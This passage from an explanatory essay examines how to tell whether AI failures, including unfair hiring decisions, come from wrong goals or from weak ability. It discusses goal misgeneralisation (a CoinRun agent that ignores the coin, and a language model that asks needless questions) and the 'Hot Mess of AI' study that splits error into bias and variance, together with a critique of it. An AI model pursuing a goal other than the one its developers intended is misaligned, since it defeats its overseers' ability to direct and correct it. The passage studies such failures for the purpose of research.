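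The bottom row is ambiguous in the opposite way, because either change alone appears to fix the whole problem. For the firm whose test was less informative about B's, a better test would end their exclusion, but so would lowering the cut-off for an interview from an 80% chance of being qualified to 70%. The disparity occurs only when the test is poor and the rule is strict, and the figures can't show which one the firm should change. That depends on what a better test costs and how many unsuitable people the firm is willing to interview.

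Changing only the objective or only the capability can also be hard. Developers usually train larger language models on more text and give them different feedback, so two published models may differ in both. A new objective may also create its own disparity. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) examined 29 language models and found that they favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. It traced this pattern partly to how developers train the models.

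Small samples also make it hard to tell whether the disparity has changed. If a firm tests its system on 200 qualified applicants from each group and selects about half of them, the standard error of the disparity is about 5 percentage points. A fall in the disparity from 20 to 17 points could then easily be due to chance, although testing all four models on the same applicants makes the comparison more precise.

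### When a system learns something else

A system can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when its stated objective is exactly what the engineers wanted. Computer scientists call this goal misgeneralisation. The system remains capable in new conditions but uses its abilities to pursue a goal that nobody intended. The standard example is a 2021 experiment by Langosco and colleagues using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so an agent that went for the coin would have earned the same reward as one that headed for the end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

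The stated objective rewarded the agent for getting the coin, so reading it would not have revealed a problem. A stronger model might only have reached the end of the level faster. Placing the coin at random in some training levels helped, because running to the end no longer earned the same reward.

A hiring system can go wrong in the same way. If a firm's best recruits all came from one university, its system may learn to favour that university whether the engineers train it on review scores, sales or length of service, because the same people did well on all of them. The disparity might then be about the same in all four cells of the experiment with weak and strong models. To find the cause, the engineers would need to test the system on applicants for whom choosing the best person conflicts with choosing the favoured university, such as excellent graduates of other universities and poor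 graduates of the favoured one. If the system reliably picked the poor graduates, it would be pursuing the wrong goal, but if its choices were erratic, it would be more natural to say that it couldn't judge unfamiliar applicants.

But even if the system reliably prefers the university, it might, as with the recruiter, either "want" its graduates or "believe" that they are better. Likewise, the CoinRun agent might have been pursuing the coin all along and learned that coins are always on the right. A system that gives each applicant a single score doesn't have separate beliefs and desires, so there may be no fact about which description is correct.

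Researchers who followed up the CoinRun experiment in 2022 proposed a practical substitute. They count a system as capable of a task if people can tune it to do the task well, with a different prompt or a little extra training, quickly compared with training a new system from scratch. By this standard, if a few dozen examples are enough to correct the hiring system, it was already capable of judging graduates of other universities, and its earlier choices were a failure of goals. If it needs as many examples as a new system would, it lacked the capability. Some cases will be borderline because "quickly" has no exact meaning. The researchers also found failures of goals in language models. One model was shown examples in which it had to ask for the values of unknowns before doing a sum, and it went on to ask questions even about sums with no unknowns.

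Some researchers now look inside the models. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to how expert a candidate seems, and moving the numbers along it changed the model's hiring decisions. Internal signals that influenced hiring differed between demographic groups even where the decisions didn't directly show a difference. If a model rates one group's expertise too low, that looks more like a mistaken belief than a dislike. But the researchers chose the direction's label, and it might also correspond to other things, such as confidence or prestige.

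### Systematic and erratic errors

A different approach is to ask a system the same question many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may give a different answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to study whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They split a model's error into two parts:

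error = bias² + variance.

Bias here is statistical bias, the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from that average. The researchers define the model's error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

Suppose two screening systems both wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, so an ordinary measure of accuracy would score them equally. One always rejects the same 20 people out of every 100, so all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The other rejects each of the 100 in one run out of five. If 1 means accept and 0 means reject, its average answer for each person is 0.8 and the right answer is 1. The squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 80%.

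Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and took tests of attitudes relevant to AI safety, such as willingness to be switched off. For most tasks, the researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. Squared distance is only one way to measure error, so they used several versions of the formula and got similar results.

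The clearest finding was that the more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This is partly because models reason for longer on harder questions. But when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more erratic, with little difference in accuracy. This doesn't quite prove that long reasoning makes models erratic, because a long argument can probably reach more of the available answers than a short one, in which case the pattern might come from the questions.

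The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Variance made up a smaller share of their remaining error on easy questions, but its share on the hardest questions stayed about the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

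They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained it to have. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives, and split bias further to explain why:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective).

The CoinRun agent's failure belongs in the first bracket, and the hospital software's in the second. Hägele and colleagues believe the second bracket was negligible in their own tasks, which had correct answers or software tests, so we can learn little from their measurements about the kind of system Pinker described. But the researchers worry that variance and the first bracket will both shrink towards zero as models improve, leaving the second bracket to account for most of the remaining error. If so, Pinker's diagnosis would apply to a growing share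 of failures.

A widely discussed critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that consistent errors needn't come from a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they weren't able to follow the program, not because they had a different goal. The critique distinguishes bias due to "a lack of ability" from bias due to "a lack of propensity", and the formula combines the two. This objection is correct, and it applies to unfair outcomes as well. A face recognition system that fails on the same dark photograph every time makes a systematic error, but it may fail only because it can't make out the face.

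The critique also argues that the share of variance is a poor measure of danger. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, even though it hardly ever makes a mistake. The critique reports that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were as erratic as smaller models' errors or less so. For example, the error-incoherence of Google's Gemma 3 models fell as size increased on four of the five groups of questions.

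One of the paper's authors replied beneath the critique that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested the more exact name "cross-sample error-consistency". The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications for AI safety. In the revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, and describe the effect of longer reasoning as their most robust finding. They still expect measured trends to predict the failures of future systems better than thought experiments do. They also questioned the contrast between ability and propensity, because a lack of ability can produce a consistent tendency. That is true, but it supports the critic's point that the consistency of a tendency isn't enough to identify its cause.

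Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance without affecting bias, so developers can make a system less erratic without changing its objective. In hiring, this could widen a disparity between groups. Suppose a model accepts a qualified A in 80% of runs and a qualified B in 40%, the same rates as the prejudiced managers in the hiring example. Running each application once produces a disparity of 40 percentage points. If the firm instead runs each one about a hundred times and follows the majority, it will accept nearly every qualified A and reject nearly every qualified B. The firm would then know that the model was treating B's differently in a systematic way, but it would still have to change the objective or improve the model to find out why.
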